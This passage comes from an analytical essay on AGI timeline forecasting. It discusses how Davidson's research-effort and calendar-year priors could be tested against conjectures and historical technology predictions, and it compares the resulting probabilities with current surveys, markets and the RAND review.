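The combined forecast and the researcher-year forecast are both about 8%, but this is a coincidence. Researcher-years contribute just over a quarter of the combined figure. The three rules for computing power contribute more than half, and the evolutionary anchor alone contributes almost two fifths.

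Davidson's low estimate of 1% uses a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, leaves out computing power and puts 20% of the weight on AGI being impossible. His high estimate of 18% uses 1/100, puts 80% of the weight on researcher-years and computing power, and mostly counts failures from a late start date. The estimates for 2100 are 5% and 35%. Davidson considers both quite extreme because several inputs push in the same direction. Hardly any of the gap between them comes from the record. In the low case, every rule gave at least a 90% chance of no AGI by 2020, so the absence of AGI barely changed the weights.

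### Conjectures and earlier technologies

AGI can first arrive only once, so testing whether a constant chance describes research well requires many comparable problems with known starting dates, including unsolved ones.

Mathematical conjectures come closest to providing a test. AI Impacts estimated that an open conjecture has a 1/170 chance of being solved each year. If that chance stayed constant, mathematicians would solve half of a group of conjectures within about 117 years. But an average rate cannot show whether the chance is constant. Testing that would require comparing how often conjectures are solved after being open for ten years and after being open for a century.

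Even this comparison would be hard to interpret, because conjectures differ in difficulty. Suppose half of them have a 2% chance of being solved each year and the other half have a 0.2% chance, and these chances never change. At first, mathematicians solve 1.1% of the open conjectures a year. After a century they have solved most of the easy ones, and the rate has fallen to 0.45%, although no conjecture has become harder.

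Davidson's formula has the same property, so a solution rate that fell with age would be consistent with a constant but unknown chance. A flat rate would be more puzzling. It could mean that all conjectures are about equally hard, or that each becomes easier over time while the easiest are solved and leave the sample.

The calendar-year and percentage rules also make the same prediction for any field that grows at a steady rate, because every year then contains the same number of percentage steps. To tell them apart, one would need both a count of the people working on each problem and either fields with different growth rates or a field whose growth rate has changed. The total number of mathematicians is a poor substitute for that count, since most never work on a given conjecture.

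The hypothesis that every researcher-year has the same chance of solving a given problem should be easier to test. In a field growing by 4.3% a year, it implies that the yearly chance of a solution would rise eightfold in fifty years. If the problems were similar enough in difficulty, a rise that large should be visible even in rough data.

Davidson lists 11 ambitious technological goals that researchers reached after a median of 75 years. Since the list contains only successes, the median depends on how long researchers in those fields had been trying. The table gives the median time that two models imply for goals reached within a given period. Both models give a 25% chance of success within the first century.

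| Years allowed for success | Median among successes, constant chance | Median among successes, ten independent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 60 years | 84 years |
| 200 | 75 years | 98 years |

A median of 75 years matches the prediction of a constant chance exactly if the fields had 200 years, and falls between the two models' predictions if they had 150. The list has only 11 cases, which is too few to tell which model fits better.

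Davidson proposes a better test for future research, which is to list the technologies that people around 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century, apply his method to each, and check whether the resulting probabilities were well calibrated. The list would include failures, because people at the time did not know which technologies would succeed. He also suggests collecting predictions from 1850 to 1920 that seemed wildly ambitious at the time and counting how many came true.

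A fairly short list of predicted technologies could be enough to test the first-trial probability. Out of twenty, about 5 should have arrived within a century if the probability is 1/300, and about 13 if it is 1/50.

Testing how the chance of success changes over time would take many more cases. If the chance is constant but unknown, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, about 57% of the successes in the first century should come in the first 50 years. If each technology required ten independent tasks, the share would be about 30%. Distinguishing these two hypotheses with a 5% risk of error in either direction would take roughly 32 successes, and therefore about 130 predictions. The real number would be higher, because technologies that depend on the same advances in materials or electronics tend to succeed or fail together.

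Even a good list of technologies would test only the calendar-year rule unless someone also estimated how much research went into each one. Davidson proposes measuring research effort for past goals as well. This would probably be easier for a large public program than for an idea that people pursued in scattered workshops and company laboratories.

AI's own milestones are another possible test, but a less useful one, because anyone choosing a first-trial probability today already knows when those milestones were reached. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. The calendar-year rule gives a 12% chance of success between 1956 and 1997 if the first-trial probability is 1/300, and 46% if it is 1/50. Davidson accepts that his framework can treat a chess program differently from AGI only through its inputs, and that the judgments behind those inputs may not change when the goal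 changes slightly.

### Testing whether progress is accelerating

A forecaster could examine the many smaller advances that lead up to a large success instead of waiting for the success itself. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate how many advances an observer would need to see to tell steady progress from acceleration. In their model, advances arrive at random times and each multiplies capability by the same factor. Under steady progress, they arrive at a constant average rate, so capability grows exponentially. Under acceleration, each advance also raises the rate at which later ones arrive, as it might if AI systems did the research.

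Let ℓ be the amount by which each idea raises the logarithm of that rate. When ℓ is small, the number of ideas needed is approximately

n = (12z²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3),

where z is 1.645 for a 5% risk of error in either direction. This simplifies to 3.19·ℓ^(−2/3). The requirement grows fairly slowly as ℓ shrinks because the difference between the two cases accumulates. After n ideas the logarithms of the two rates differ by about nℓ, and the total evidence is proportional to ℓ²n³. If each idea adds half as much acceleration, the observer needs only 1.6 times as many ideas.

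Li and colleagues illustrate their model with parameters for fully automated AI research, but they do not offer these as a forecast. With those parameters, the formula gives about 130 ideas if each improves capability by 1%, by which point capability would have grown 3.6-fold. If each idea improves capability by 10%, the formula gives about 29 ideas, and capability would have grown 16-fold.

Li and colleagues made the test as easy as possible. The observer sees every idea, knows the original rate and the size of the possible acceleration, and makes a single decision at the end. If the observer doesn't know the original rate, their calculations suggest the test needs about 60% more ideas, though they have not proved this. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of ideas is enough.

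Real observers also have to decide what counts as an idea. Li and colleagues discuss the 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, that OpenAI released in October 2026. The number fell to 719 a day later because of a sign error. An observer could count these as hundreds of ideas or as only a few important ones.

The test concerns the speed of progress, while the percentage rule also concerns the chance that progress produces AGI. If A began to grow faster, each year would contain more 1% increases in A, but each increase could still have the same chance of producing AGI. Evidence of acceleration would therefore be a reason to expect AGI sooner, but not evidence against a constant chance per percent. Testing whether the chance is constant would require knowing whether later advances are more likely than earlier ones to complete AGI, and a count of ideas cannot show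 this.

### Comparison with current forecasts

Most current forecasts give AGI a much higher chance of arriving soon than the percentage rule does. The following table compares the 5.0% calculated earlier with figures that Sarma and colleagues collected for RAND in early 2026.

| Forecast | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | Machines that outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
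| The same survey | Full automation of labor | Median 2116 |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing power | Definitions vary | Central estimates in the 2030s |
| Metaculus, a forecasting platform | Systems that pass set capability thresholds, in some cases including robotics | About five years away, as of 2025 |
| Some forecasters, including leaders of AI companies | Definitions vary | Within one to four years |
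| Percentage rule, from the end of 2026 | Davidson's AGI | 5.0% by 2036 |

Different definitions of AGI explain part of the gap. Sarma and colleagues mainly use the term for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, a less demanding standard than doing virtually every cognitive task at no more than human cost. They also report that the wording of a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. But they find that people who share a definition, have similar training and look at the same data still disagree substantially.

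The rest of the gap has to come from evidence that Davidson's isolated forecaster does not have. By Bayes' rule, moving from the 5.0% to a 50% chance of AGI by 2036 requires evidence that is 19 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as it is otherwise. Starting from the calendar-year forecast of 2.6%, the evidence must be 37 times as likely. Matching the surveyed researchers' median of 2047 requires weaker evidence. If research keeps growing by 11% a year, the percentage rule gives about a 10% chance by the end of 2047, so evidence nine times as likely would be enough.

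A factor of 19 is large but not absurd, since three independent pieces of evidence that each favored early AGI by a factor of 2.7 would be enough. The usual evidence, however, is not independent. Sarma and colleagues find predictive value in trends in computing power, capital investment and scaling laws. But companies invest partly because scaling has worked, and much of the money pays for computing power, so counting each trend in full would overstate the case for early AGI.

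The same kind of evidence can also lower the estimate at one time and raise it at another. When Davidson wrote his report, he thought the state of AI should lower the chance of AGI in the next few years, because systems were still far from being able to run a company, write a novel or do scientific research. A forecaster in late 2026 would probably raise the near-term chance instead, because AI systems do part of the work at the leading AI companies. Davidson considered economic history ambiguous. American income per head has grown at a very steady rate for 150 years, which counts against an imminent break in the trend, but some models of world output over much longer periods predict much faster growth this century.

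There is no track record to show which of these forecasts deserves more trust. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and Davidson's model shares it. Sarma and colleagues also find it significant that surveys, markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates. This shift is some evidence for earlier dates, but the people behind these forecasts follow the same news and often read one another's work.

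The researchers' forecasts are also unstable. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between surveys taken a year apart. Davidson's researcher-year forecast for 2036 falls only from 8% to 5% over six years without AGI. But the rule ignores what AI systems can do, so its stability isn't evidence of accuracy.

The RAND review suggests that the method is now marginal in AGI forecasting. Its methods chapter has sections on expert surveys, crowd forecasts and prediction markets, models based on computing power, trend extrapolation, and market signals, but none on priors derived from research effort. But the review calls for more varied methods and for help from historians of technology, who would be well placed to compile the list of predictions from 1920.

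It also recommends forecasts that show how the outcome depends on people's decisions. The percentage rule can do this in a limited way, since it gives a different probability for each hiring path.

Some people may believe that AGI has already arrived. As of the end of 2020, the chance of AGI by the end of 2026 was about 3% under the percentage rule and 1.6% under the calendar-year rule. If those people are right, AGI's arrival was about twice as likely under the percentage rule, which would raise the weight on researcher-years from 44% to about 60%. That would still leave considerable doubt about which rule is correct.
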